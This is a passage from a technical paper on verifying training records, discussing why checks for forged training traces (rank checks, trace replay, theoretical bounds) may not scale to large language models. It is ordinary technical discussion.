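The forging experiments used networks with at most 5.7 million parameters, and most of the detection methods become harder to apply as models and datasets grow. The rank check, for example, needs more parameters than examples. Baluta and colleagues mention a version of the T5 language model that has about 220 million parameters and that developers can train on a web dataset of roughly 365 million records. The matrix for the full dataset would have more columns (examples) than rows (parameters), so its columns would be linearly dependent and the check could not be conclusive.

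Replaying a trace has no such limit in principle, but it takes as much computation as the original training if the verifier repeats every step. Storage is also a problem, because a checkpoint of a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights takes 16 gigabytes, and 100,000 of them take 1.6 petabytes. Checking only some of the steps reduces the computation but may miss steps the owner forged.

The large-batch theorem applies to models of any size whose updates average over independent examples. The volume bound also applies at any size if the model meets its smoothness conditions, though its constants may make it useless. Neither result predicts how close a forger could get in practice. Developers often train large models with large batches and bfloat16 arithmetic, which should make forging a single example easiest to hide. So the measurements on small networks can't rule out that an owner of a large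 model could deny having used a particular document.
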